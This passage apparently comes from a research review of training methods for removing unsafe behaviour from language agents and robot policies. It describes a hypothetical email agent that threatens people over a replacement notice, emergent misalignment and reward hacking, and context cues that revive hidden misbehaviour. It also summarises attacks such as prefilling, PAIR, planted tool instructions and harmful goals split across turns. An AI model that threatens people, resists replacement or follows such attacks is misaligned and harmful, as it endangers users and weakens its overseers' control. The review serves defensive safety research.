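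The larger student model had 32 billion parameters and had already been trained on 2,000 runs by the expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that point the student solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Further training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised its score to 36.0%. Training on a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs raised it to 39.0% with about two thirds as much data, and adding more complete runs brought it to 40.0%.

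When the researchers also trained on the student's turns in the corrected runs, the score dropped to 31.8%, losing nearly all the gain. The same mistake could be worse in safety training, because if the student writes a threat and the expert then apologizes, training on the whole transcript would teach the threat as well as the apology.

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The teacher labels every state, even when the student acts. The researchers compared this method with four others: a single handover from student to teacher; SFT on the teacher's successful runs; on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities throughout the run; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that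 rewards whole runs for success.

| Training method | Issues solved, 4-billion-parameter student | Issues solved, 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single handover to the teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing, as in DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

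The scores are for 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. GRPO used only 293 training tasks, while the others used 2,338, so its results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's in states the student had reached itself. Under SFT on the teacher's runs, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training raised it to about 0.126, making the student a worse imitator in its own runs. With turn-by-turn mixing, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

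Both studies counted solved issues and did not measure safety. An agent could solve more issues while becoming no less likely to delete files it shouldn't touch. Correcting unsafe behavior also differs from teaching a skill. When a student can't find a bug, the expert supplies the skill it lacks, but when an agent threatens people in quarrels, the corrections must displace a strong response it already has.

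### The first few words of an answer

An earlier case of the same coverage problem involves chat models answering a single request. Each token a model writes becomes part of the state for the next one, so an answer is a short episode. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base models. They measured how much each pair's predictions differed at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

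Changing the opening words of an answer is often enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any training. They then wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer for the safety-trained models, a technique called prefilling. As the forced opening grew longer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%, so the models' usual safe openings had been masking a disposition to answer harmfully.

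Qi and colleagues trace the gap to the training data. People writing demonstrations don't naturally start helping with a burglary and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, but it doesn't fill the gap either. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

To fix this, they wrote the missing examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Training on these made the safety-trained model differ from its base model further into the answer. It also made the model more robust to prefilling, repeated random sampling, and attacks that append an optimized string to the request. The training data needed to contain both a harmful opening and a recovery from it, but the opening did not have to come from the model itself.

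Later work broadly supports the diagnosis. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to models learning to stay consistent with what they have already written, and suggests that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening tokens. It calls for models that can recover at any point in an answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that safety behavior is similarly concentrated inside models, including a finding that 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect on it.

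*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but proposes to use that shallowness. Its method trains a model to write an explicit assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The trained and untrained models then differ throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and converge afterwards. The method removes the dependence on a refusal phrase, but the convergence suggests that little would protect the model if it decided wrongly.

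### On-policy training against fixed demonstrations

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly testing whether training on states the model reaches itself makes a difference. It compares two training methods that use the same prompts and the same teacher, which is the model itself with an added safety instruction. In the off-policy method, the teacher writes safe answers in advance, and SFT trains the ordinary model to reproduce them. In the on-policy method, the ordinary model writes its own answer, which may be harmful, and training moves its probabilities at every token toward the teacher's.

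Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the on-policy method scored 0.3 to 8.9 points higher, with an average gain of 4.0, on a 100-point safety scale that counts both harmful answers and needless refusals. The gain was most consistent under prefilling, where the model must recover from a bad start. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, prefilling succeeded in 14.3% of attempts after off-policy training and 3.6% after on-policy training. On two other models, the rate fell to zero.

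The advantage did not hold against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the harmful request in response to feedback. The on-policy method did worse than SFT against it on three of the five models, including a rise from 8.6% to 12.8% on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A model's ordinary answers to ordinary prompts apparently don't include the states that a persistent attacker can find.

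The comparison also changes both the states and the labels. The on-policy method uses the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token, whereas SFT uses only the token in the demonstration. Some of the improvement may therefore come from richer labels rather than from the choice of states.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used full distributions in both conditions and examined the effect of further training. Their teacher was a small model whose developers had built safety into its original training data, for example by rewriting unsafe web pages. The researchers trained students from it on-policy and off-policy, then fine-tuned every model on unrelated school mathematics problems. The table gives the average rate of harmful compliance on four sets of harmful requests.

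| Student's training | Before the mathematics training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Off-policy, from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| On-policy, from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| On-policy, from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% |

Before the mathematics training, the second and fourth students would have looked nearly the same to a tester. Afterwards, the off-policy student complied three times as often. The third student's result shows that on-policy training was not enough without a robust teacher. The safety-pretrained teacher had also received the same ordinary safety training, and its compliance rate rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%, so even the best student acquired only part of its teacher's durability.

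This comparison is also confounded, because the two conditions measured the distance between student and teacher in opposite directions, which can change what a student learns. The benefit was limited too. When Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the mathematics data with harmful examples, the best student complied with 51.0% of requests on a separate test, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety training. When they replaced 20% or more, the two methods performed about the same.

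### Learning from an agent's unsafe runs

In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) train tool-using agents on repaired versions of their own failures. They run the agent on a set of tasks and use automatic checks to find runs in which it obeyed a planted instruction, carried out a harmful request, or refused a legitimate one. The same model is then given the failed run and the checker's feedback, and proposes several repairs. The researchers execute each repair from the original starting point, where the environment allows it, and score it again. They train the agent on the repairs that score well, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning.

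After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent followed planted instructions in 54.0% of held-out attacks, down from 81.2%. Its compliance with harmful requests fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. The share of legitimate tasks it completed while under attack rose from 13.2% to 39.2%, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. Without the reinforcement learning, the figures were 57.2% for planted instructions and 17.2% for harmful requests, so SFT on repaired failures accounted for most of the change.

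Still, more than half of the planted instructions worked. The main comparisons are with prompting methods and filters that screen for attacks, so they don't show how SFT on another model's safe runs would have done. Unlike DAgger, the method replaces the failed run from the beginning instead of continuing from the bad state. A repair can teach the email agent not to send the hostile message, but it gives the agent little practice at calming the quarrel that follows if it does.

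Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, do train on continuations. They study attacks that spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests. For example, a user asks for one function that returns the text of a delete command, another that returns the name of the top-level folder, and finally a script that runs the two together. They run the unprotected agent through such a conversation and stop it just before it responds to the last request. To get a label, they give the same model the whole goal in one explicit request, where the danger is easier to recognize, and check its answers for a safe one. They use that answer, typically a refusal that ends the task, as the desired action for the original history.

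The success rate of 365 multi-turn attacks fell from 62.2% to 5.5% for one agent, from 48.2% to zero for a second, and from 65.8% to 7.9% for a third. The training used only 55 conversations, all involving file management. On eight kinds of tools absent from the training, such as databases and online shops, attack success rates were between zero and 6.8%. None of 50 harmless tasks led to an unnecessary refusal.

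But Dai and colleagues kept the agent's own parameters fixed and trained an add-on that reads the history before each action and feeds eight vectors into the model. Removing the add-on would restore the original agent, against which attacks succeeded at rates of up to 66%. Their result shows that corrections on risky histories can generalize to new tools, and that an agent can behave safely over a wide range of states while its original parameters still contain everything that produced its unsafe behavior.

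### What the agent's own runs leave out

Training runs often miss rare states. A situation that arises once in 10,000 runs has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in 1,000 training runs. The shortage can also get worse as training succeeds, because when the agent starts fewer quarrels, there are fewer to label. DAgger reduces this problem by keeping the data from earlier rounds, whereas a method that trains only on fresh runs gradually loses those examples.

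Developers can also create rare states deliberately, as Qi and colleagues did with harmful openings and Dai and colleagues did with scripted attacks. But they need to know in advance which states to create, which is a serious limitation when an unsafe disposition has no known trigger.

The expert's corrections can also be wrong. When Yin and colleagues trained on repairs without the second round of checks, the agent complied with 28.1% of harmful requests instead of 12.5%. Fu and colleagues found that students ended up less harmful when the safety instruction turned more of the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones. A more capable expert does not necessarily provide safer corrections. In a small test by Dai and colleagues with 30 harmful tasks, no attacks succeeded after training on labels from the agent's own model, while 36.7% succeeded after training on labels from Kimi K2.5, a different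 and more capable model.

An expert that is safe in its own runs may be unsafe in the learner's. Suppose the expert never starts quarrels, but would make a threat in 5% of its turns if it took over in the middle of one. If the learner opened a 100-step episode with a threat, that threat would count as 1 and the expert would make about five more in the quarrel that followed, so u would be about 6 instead of 1. The learner would also copy the expert's threats, because they would be labels in its training data. Before using a model as the expert, developers should therefore test it on histories in which the learner has already behaved unsafely.

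Even a perfect expert labels only the states that the agent reaches in the environment where it runs, so external shift remains a problem. Results from Dai and colleagues suggest that the size of the problem depends on what changes. Their method carried over well to unfamiliar tools when the attack still came from the user over several turns. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark where the malicious instructions arrive in the data that tools return, the success rate of attacks on the first agent fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%.

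## What robot policies show

Robotics researchers were cloning human behavior, and fixing the resulting policies, long before anyone did so with language agents. The car described earlier, which brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking, is a standard example of a policy that errs by relying on its own last action. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why, and the two main explanations have different implications for whether more demonstrations would help.

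### Why the car keeps braking

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) offers one explanation, which they call causal confusion. They imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy with a view of the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. If the dashboard is hidden, the policy has to rely on what causes drivers to brake, such as a pedestrian in the road. They consider it the telltale sign of causal confusion when extra information makes a policy worse.

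To test this, they added the expert's previous action to the inputs of policies for two control tasks and three Atari games. The policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly with or without it. In Pong, policies given the previous action predicted the expert better but scored lower when they played. The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a video game's driving environment. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the driver better than one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

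Spencer and colleagues reply that this is ordinary covariate shift, driven by feedback. A true confounder is something the policy can't observe, but the recordings include both the previous state and the previous action. With unlimited demonstrations of every situation and a model able to represent the driver's policy, cloning would learn the right rule. With less data or a weaker model, some error remains, mostly in the few moments when the shortcut fails.

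If a driver repeats the previous action in 98% of 10,000 recorded frames, a policy that always repeats its last action is right 98% of the time on those recordings, even though it never responds to a traffic light. A hundred times as many recordings would leave its score at 98% but would raise the number of frames in which the driver changes action from 200 to 20,000. Spencer and colleagues argue that a flexible enough model will eventually learn from those frames. De Haan and colleagues argue that the shortcut can survive a great deal of such data, and that it is better to break the link deliberately, for example by asking the expert what to do when the brake light is on and the road is clear. They train a network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then query the expert only where the resulting policies disagree. This took far fewer queries than DAgger.

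The experiments fit both accounts to some extent. Policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match policies that didn't, or never matched them with the amounts tested. But Spencer and colleagues got better results when they repeated experiments from papers that had reported poor cloning performance, including de Haan and colleagues', which suggests that the data contained the right rule all along. They concede that even infinite data won't help if the driver reacts to something the policy can't observe.

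In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) freeze a robot's original policy and train a small network to add a correction to each movement. The network's target is the human operator's action minus the original policy's action. If the network also receives the original action as an input, it can cancel that action and try to produce the operator's whole movement itself. They prove that its task is then equivalent to behavior cloning from scratch, and they argue that no amount of data removes this shortcut. In simulation, a robot placing a thermal pad succeeded in 57.5% of trials without corrections, 40.0% when the network received the original action, and 95.0% when it didn't.

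The proof does not settle the older dispute. Cloning the operator's whole movement would work with enough takeovers and a large enough network. It fails here because the network is small and was trained on only a few takeovers, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' explanation.

### Safe examples and dangerous tasks

Demonstrations can also fail to teach a distinction because they contain only one side of it. If every recorded task is safe, the recordings don't show that danger is a reason to stop. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests what vision-language-action models learn from such data. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

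HazardArena pairs each hazardous task with a safe one that needs the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. The pairing helps distinguish caution from inability, since a robot that can't do the safe task may fail at the hazardous one for the same reason. Chen and colleagues also record when a robot "commits" to a hazardous task, meaning that its hand or the object reaches a position from which harm is imminent. A robot that carries a fork to the socket and then drops it has committed without completing the task.

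Four models were fine-tuned on 1,000 safe demonstrations, 100 for each of ten tasks, and two were later retrained with refusals added. The table gives averages over the ten pairs in simulation.

| Policy and fine-tuning data | Completes safe task | Completes hazardous task | Commits to hazardous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, safe tasks only | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter, safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
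| NORA, safe tasks only | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0, safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| VLA-Adapter, safe tasks and refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, safe tasks and refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

Among the models trained only on safe tasks, those that did better on these tasks also completed the hazardous ones more often. Both rates also rose during each model's training. OpenVLA-OFT looks the safest only because it rarely finished any task. The clearest exception was a task with an egg and a microwave, where π0 committed to the action in 11% of hazardous runs and 35% of safe ones. The gap could reflect some caution or just trouble with the object.

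Nobody had given these policies an unsafe disposition, and their fine-tuning data contained no hazardous instructions. HazardArena therefore tests whether safe examples teach a robot to avoid harm, not whether they remove a habit it already has. The result is still a warning against curating demonstrations that are safe but never show the agent declining to do harm. The email agent's transcripts do show it declining to threaten someone. Training it on ordinary, well-handled correspondence instead might only make it better at writing emails of every kind, including threats.

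To teach refusal, Chen and colleagues generated as many refusal demonstrations as there were demonstrations of safe tasks. In each refusal, the robot receives a hazardous instruction, moves toward the work area, and returns to its resting position before committing to the action. Adding these demonstrations nearly eliminated hazardous behavior without reducing success on the safe tasks. Most of the remaining failures involved pairs of safe and hazardous tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had partly learned surface patterns.

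The effect was even larger in tests on a real robot arm, which used a soft mannequin in place of the baby and a disconnected power strip. When trained on safe demonstrations alone, π0 completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of hazardous ones. Adding refusals to the training data reduced hazardous completions to 0.4%, while safe completions were 47.4%. With refusals added, π0 never completed the dangerous handover in 100 trials, although this was one of the harder cases in simulation.

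HazardArena generates refusals from the same scenarios it uses for testing, so these figures show only that robots can learn to refuse the kinds of hazard in their training data. A robot that has learned not to put metal in a socket might still pour water on a laptop if nobody has demonstrated that refusal.

The robot policies start from vision-language models that have learned a great deal about the world, so they might already have the knowledge needed to recognize hazards. When Chen and colleagues had a separate vision-language model judge the tasks, it identified every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every case of property damage. They suspect that training on movements suppresses or bypasses such knowledge. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that robot models lose some of their language ability in this training, and that simple changes to the wording of an instruction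 can disrupt their actions. But the safety judge was a different model from the robot policies, so its answers don't show whether the policies had the same knowledge.

### What human takeovers can fix

Robot developers often correct a policy with human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it starts to go wrong. Developers then add the person's actions to the earlier demonstrations and train on both. This is more practical than standard DAgger, in which an expert labels every state the policy visits and may have to name the correct joint angles for thousands of camera frames. However, the data depend on when the person chooses to step in.

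In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used these corrections to test a common explanation for why some robot policies work better when they look less often. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements and carry out several of them before looking again, which is called open-loop execution. Policies trained on human demonstrations often do best this way, even though looking after every movement should work better. The usual explanation is compounding error, because fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong. If that were the main cause, corrections to the robot's own mistakes should mostly help the policies that look most often, allowing them to catch up with the others.

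The test task was to attach a leg to a table in simulation. The researchers started with policies trained on 200 demonstrations and ran three rounds of 40 corrections each. They did this separately for five settings of how many movements the robot made per look, from 1 to 15. A person marked where each failed run had gone wrong, and an expert continued from that point. The corrections reduced basic errors such as missed insertions, but they hardly changed which setting worked best. Robots still hovered over the leg, repeatedly lining up without picking it up.

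The corrections failed to fix this because the policy received only its two most recent camera frames. The scripted expert that produced its demonstrations sometimes paused or realigned for a period set by a hidden counter. Two frames can't show how long a pause has lasted, so a policy that checks the camera after every movement may keep pausing. The corrections came from an expert that paused and realigned in the same way, so they could not resolve the ambiguity and may have reinforced it.

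When Zeng and colleagues switched to an expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, policies did best in all four simulated tasks if they took a new observation after every movement. Seeing more frames also helped. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and took new observations often succeeded in up to 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Compounding error did matter with only 100 demonstrations. The correction experiment covered a single task, but it shows that training an agent on its own mistakes can't teach it to use information it doesn't receive.

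These results are also relevant to the braking car example. Robot policies usually see very few frames, partly because researchers worry about causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the "copycat problem", in which a policy that sees a history learns to repeat its previous action. Longer histories helped here, and they helped more with more data. This fits Spencer and colleagues' view that enough data and a suitable model can overcome the problem.

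### Going back before trying again

When a human operator takes over from a robot in a bad position, they typically show it how to push forward. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead asked operators to move the robot back to a familiar position, complete the current step, and then end the run. Such recoveries are rare in ordinary demonstrations. Only 3.68% of episodes in a sample from DROID, a widely used robot dataset, contained one.

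Going back helps if returning to a familiar position is easier than completing the step. For example, a robot can hold a hanger above a shirt in many acceptable ways, but there are few ways to get it into the collar. If each attempt succeeds half the time and a failed attempt does no lasting damage, a robot that can make four attempts fails at all of them about 6% of the time.

Hu and colleagues compared this method with human-gated DAgger on three real two-armed tasks, and it did better on all of them: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeout box. On the shirt task, they also compared it with collecting additional full demonstrations, and it did equally well with at most half as much data. It reached 78.3% success with 5 hours of data, while an earlier project reached 75% with about 89 hours. That last comparison is rougher because the robots and setups differed.

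In later rounds of training, the robots made more recoveries and succeeded more often. The recoveries may not have caused the improvement, since the policies had also received more data on the task. Still, a robot that can get back to a familiar position doesn't have to avoid every mistake. The method helps less when the first mistake does the damage, as with a dropped glass or a sent email.

### Corrected failures in new scenes

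Hu and colleagues varied the starting positions but tested the same tasks, so their results are weak evidence about whether a corrected failure would return in a new setting. Guo and colleagues provide better evidence. They created 260 variants of three simulated household tasks, with different camera angles and robot starting positions. Operators took over from the robot only in 182 of these, and the researchers measured success in the other 78. They split the scenes for five further tasks in the same way. Across three kinds of model, corrections raised success by 19 to 36 percentage points in scenes where nobody had taken over.

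However, the corrections did not eliminate failures. Before them, the robot model π0.5 had never hung a picture or attached a camera to a tripod in the held-out scenes. Afterward, it succeeded at each task 30% of the time. We can't tell from these success rates whether the remaining failures repeated the mistake the operator had corrected or were new ones.

The same researchers compared three ways to use about two hours of human effort on a real task, plugging connectors into a power strip. The original π0.5 succeeded in 10.0% of trials. Human-gated DAgger, which retrained the whole model, succeeded in 20.0%, and the small correction network described earlier succeeded in 53.3%. HIL-SERL, which combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning, succeeded in only 3.3%. Each method had 30 trials, so human-gated DAgger had six successes to the original model's three and may not have helped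 at all. The correction network's lead, with 16 successes, is much clearer.

That network masks failures by design. The original policy stays frozen, and a training penalty pulls the corrections toward zero in states far from any takeover, so the robot goes back to its old behavior there. The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, but described each takeover in its next prompt. After two or three takeovers at the same failure, that type of failure often largely stopped. The corrections helped in new situations although the original model stayed the same, as with Dai and colleagues' add-on for language agents.

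A robot can fail in a new situation even when its demonstrations taught the necessary skill. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using robot models that predict future camera images as well as movements and were trained on objects that stay still. When an object moved while the robot was reaching for it, the robot often continued toward the old position, even though the new one was visible.

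To measure this, they moved the object at different stages of a grasp and recorded how far the planned grasp moved with it. A value near 1 means the plan followed the object, and a value near 0 means it didn't. For one model, the average fell from 0.885 at the start to 0.063 after 48 movements. The demonstrations contained each arm position and each object position, but not the combinations that a moving object produces.

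Park and colleagues then edited the camera image so that the robot appeared to be in its starting position, with the object where it would be at the moment of the grasp. The model planned a correct grasp, and the robot joined this plan from its actual position. In simulation, this method did better than every other method tested, including some trained on moving objects, and it needed no retraining. The model already had the skill but didn't use it when the combination of arm and object was unfamiliar.

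Developers could run a similar check on the email agent. If it makes threats in the middle of a quarrel, they could give it the same replacement notice in a fresh conversation. If it declines to make threats there, it has learned to decline, but the history of the quarrel keeps it from doing so. By the definition used earlier, it still has a disposition to make threats in quarrels, but the developers would know that starting a new conversation might help as much as collecting more examples of declining.

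### From robots to language agents

The braking car's problem applies directly to language agents, because an agent's own words are always part of its input. If the agent stays polite throughout every curated transcript, each polite message predicts the next one well. The transcripts would then fit the rule "continue in the tone of the last message" almost as well as "stay polite", and the two rules differ only after the agent has written something hostile. Hiding the history, as one might hide the dashboard light, would also hide information the agent needs to do its job. Examples in which the agent recovers from its own hostile message would distinguish the two rules without hiding the history.

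The lesson about missing information also applies when an agent works from a summary of a long conversation. If the summary leaves out that a user refused permission, nothing in the agent's input will explain corrections that depend on the refusal.

HazardArena's central result may apply less fully to language agents. Its models had to learn to produce movements, whereas a language agent is fine-tuned on text, the medium of most of its earlier training, so there is less reason to expect fine-tuning to disconnect its behavior from what it learned about harm. Chen and colleagues also had to record near-completions, because a robot trying to plug a fork into a socket may miss by a few millimeters. This matters less for language agents, which rarely lack the skill to finish a harmful task such as writing a threat.

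Much of the difficulty with sockets, pauses and moving objects comes from physical precision and timing, which matter far less in text. Corrections are also easier to collect for language agents, because developers can save a sandbox at any step and restore it exactly, while a robot's operator may have to reset the scene by hand.

Developers may not want to rely on a robot's task policy alone when the robot can break things. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds a model trained to predict failures a few steps ahead and a separate recovery policy trained to avoid them. When the predicted risk of a proposed movement is too high, the robot uses the recovery policy's movement instead. This reduced failures that needed human help by 73.1% while real robots practiced their tasks. The safeguard was on during these measurements, so the figure doesn't show how safely the task policy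 would act without it.

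## Unsafe behavior that returns when a cue is present

Most of the failures described so far happened in situations that the demonstrations left out, such as a quarrel or a moving object. Sometimes a much smaller difference is enough to trigger unsafe behavior. The bad examples a model once learned from may share a recognizable feature, such as a file format or a turn of phrase. If the corrective demonstrations lack that feature, the model can match all of them and still misbehave when the feature appears.

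### How a feature becomes a cue

Suppose the email agent learned to make threats from old transcripts that showed every message as structured data, with labeled fields for sender, date and text. The developers' new, corrected transcripts all show messages as plain text. The rule "make threats when messages have labeled fields, and otherwise don't" then fits both sets of transcripts perfectly.

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how training can produce this rule. Let z be 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the log-odds of an unsafe response be b + wz. (Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) The number b is the general tendency to act unsafely, and w is the extra tendency tied to the cue. Every bad example contains the cue, so each training step on one raises b and w equally. The good examples lack the cue, so they lower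 b and don't change w. The figures below are invented.

| Training | b | w | Unsafe without the cue | Unsafe with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Bad examples only | −2 | 4 | 12% | 88% |
| Bad examples, then good ones | −8 | 4 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Bad and good examples together | −8 | 10 | 0.03% | 88% |

Correcting the model afterwards also lowers the unsafe rate when the cue is present, from 88% to 1.8%, because b affects the response with or without the cue. The rate is still about seven times the original model's because w has not fallen. If the model trains on good and bad examples together, the bad ones continue to push it toward unsafe responses, so w grows to cancel the fall in b and the cue remains just as effective.

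### A flaw with a known origin

Researchers have studied such cues mainly in models with emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In a simple case from OpenAI, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank.

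In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

This flaw is better suited to a study of correction than the email agent's threats because researchers know which data caused it, so they can guess what the cues might be. They also have the model from before the bad training for comparison.

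### Correction after the bad training

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the correction most like fine-tuning on curated demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then fine-tuned them again on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign chat examples. The user messages came from an Anthropic dataset, and the original GPT-4.1 generated the answers.

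They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, including how to make a quick buck and what it would do as ruler of the world. In the standard test, the model saw only the question. In the other, they added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to write its answer inside a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data. Another model judged whether each answer was misaligned.

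Before any correction, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt evoked coding, according to figures Dubiński and colleagues quote from the original research on emergent misalignment. These figures are only a rough baseline because the coding prompts may have differed. After further training on 10,000 benign examples, the rate on standard questions was between zero and 0.1%. With the coding prompt it was 0.41%, about ten times as high, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt.

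The 0.41% rate is roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 across the three copies of the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained. All of them came from two of the eight questions, where the rate averaged about 1.6%. A test with one or two different questions could have found no misaligned answers, or considerably more.

With the cue present, the rate of misaligned answers fell to a tiny fraction of its starting value but stayed above the original model's, so by the definitions used earlier this is neither full removal nor masking. If the starting rate was near 65%, training on ordinary chat examples that never used the coding format eliminated about 99% of the misaligned answers in that format. That is hard to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning adds only a local exception.

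Even this small remaining rate of misaligned answers could matter for a heavily used agent. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary requests, since researchers chose the eight questions because they tend to draw out such answers.

The pattern held across models and datasets. After 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but still gave some with the coding prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same difference even after about 43,000 examples. Replacing the Anthropic prompts with prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, also left a gap between answers with and without the coding prompt. Other reminders of code also brought out misaligned answers, including a template for a web application and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

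The questions measured broad misalignment, so the results don't show whether the corrected models still wrote insecure code when asked for a program. The models had learned to write insecure code directly from the bad examples, and the benign chats didn't have to include any programming. A developer who cared about insecure code would have to test for it separately.

### Good and bad examples in one training set

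Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on a single dataset that mixed the insecure code with the benign chats. The models again looked safe on standard questions. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The results were very different with the coding prompt.

| Share of insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, with the coding prompt |
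|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Replacing most of the insecure code with benign chats hardly changed how GPT-4o behaved when given the coding prompt. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, its misalignment rate under that prompt was more than 50 times the 0.41% that remained when it was trained on the benign chats after the insecure code. With only 5% insecure code, the coding prompt still brought out some misalignment.

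These results provide little evidence about how much masking remains after a correction, because the mixing experiment never corrected the model's behavior in coding contexts, where training kept reinforcing insecure code until the end. In the sequential experiment, the second round of training contained no insecure code, so nothing reinforced the old behavior while the general tendency fell. The bottom two rows of the invented table differ in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that benign data reduces a general component of misalignment without fully erasing a component tied to context.

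The mixing result is instead a warning about curation. Suppose the developers of the email agent collect several thousand transcripts, and their filter misses some, 5% of the total, in which the agent quietly pressures someone. If most of the missed transcripts come from one client, whose messages have a distinctive layout, the trained agent may behave well everywhere except in that client's inbox.

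In a second mixture, the good and bad examples were nearly alike. Dubiński and colleagues made a dataset of recipes in which every fish or seafood recipe included something poisonous and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o trained on a version with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the damage.

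On some questions, the misalignment rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training mixture and then declined as the share rose. Repeated training runs confirmed these peaks. More bad data therefore does not always make the cue stronger, and an average over eight questions can hide a serious failure on one of them.

### Safe in chat, unsafe in agentic work

All of these tests used single questions, sometimes with a coding instruction attached. An agent's working environment differs from a chat far more than these prompts do, because it contains tools, files and long histories, any of which could act as a cue.

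MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this difference in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models had learned to reward hack, getting high scores by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, and had become broadly misaligned as a result. They then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

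This was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model writes its own answers and training rewards the ones that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Because it was not SFT, the 70% can't be used to estimate how much bad behavior would remain after training on demonstrations. It is also the highest figure across several tests, and these models had learned their bad behavior differently from the models trained on insecure code.

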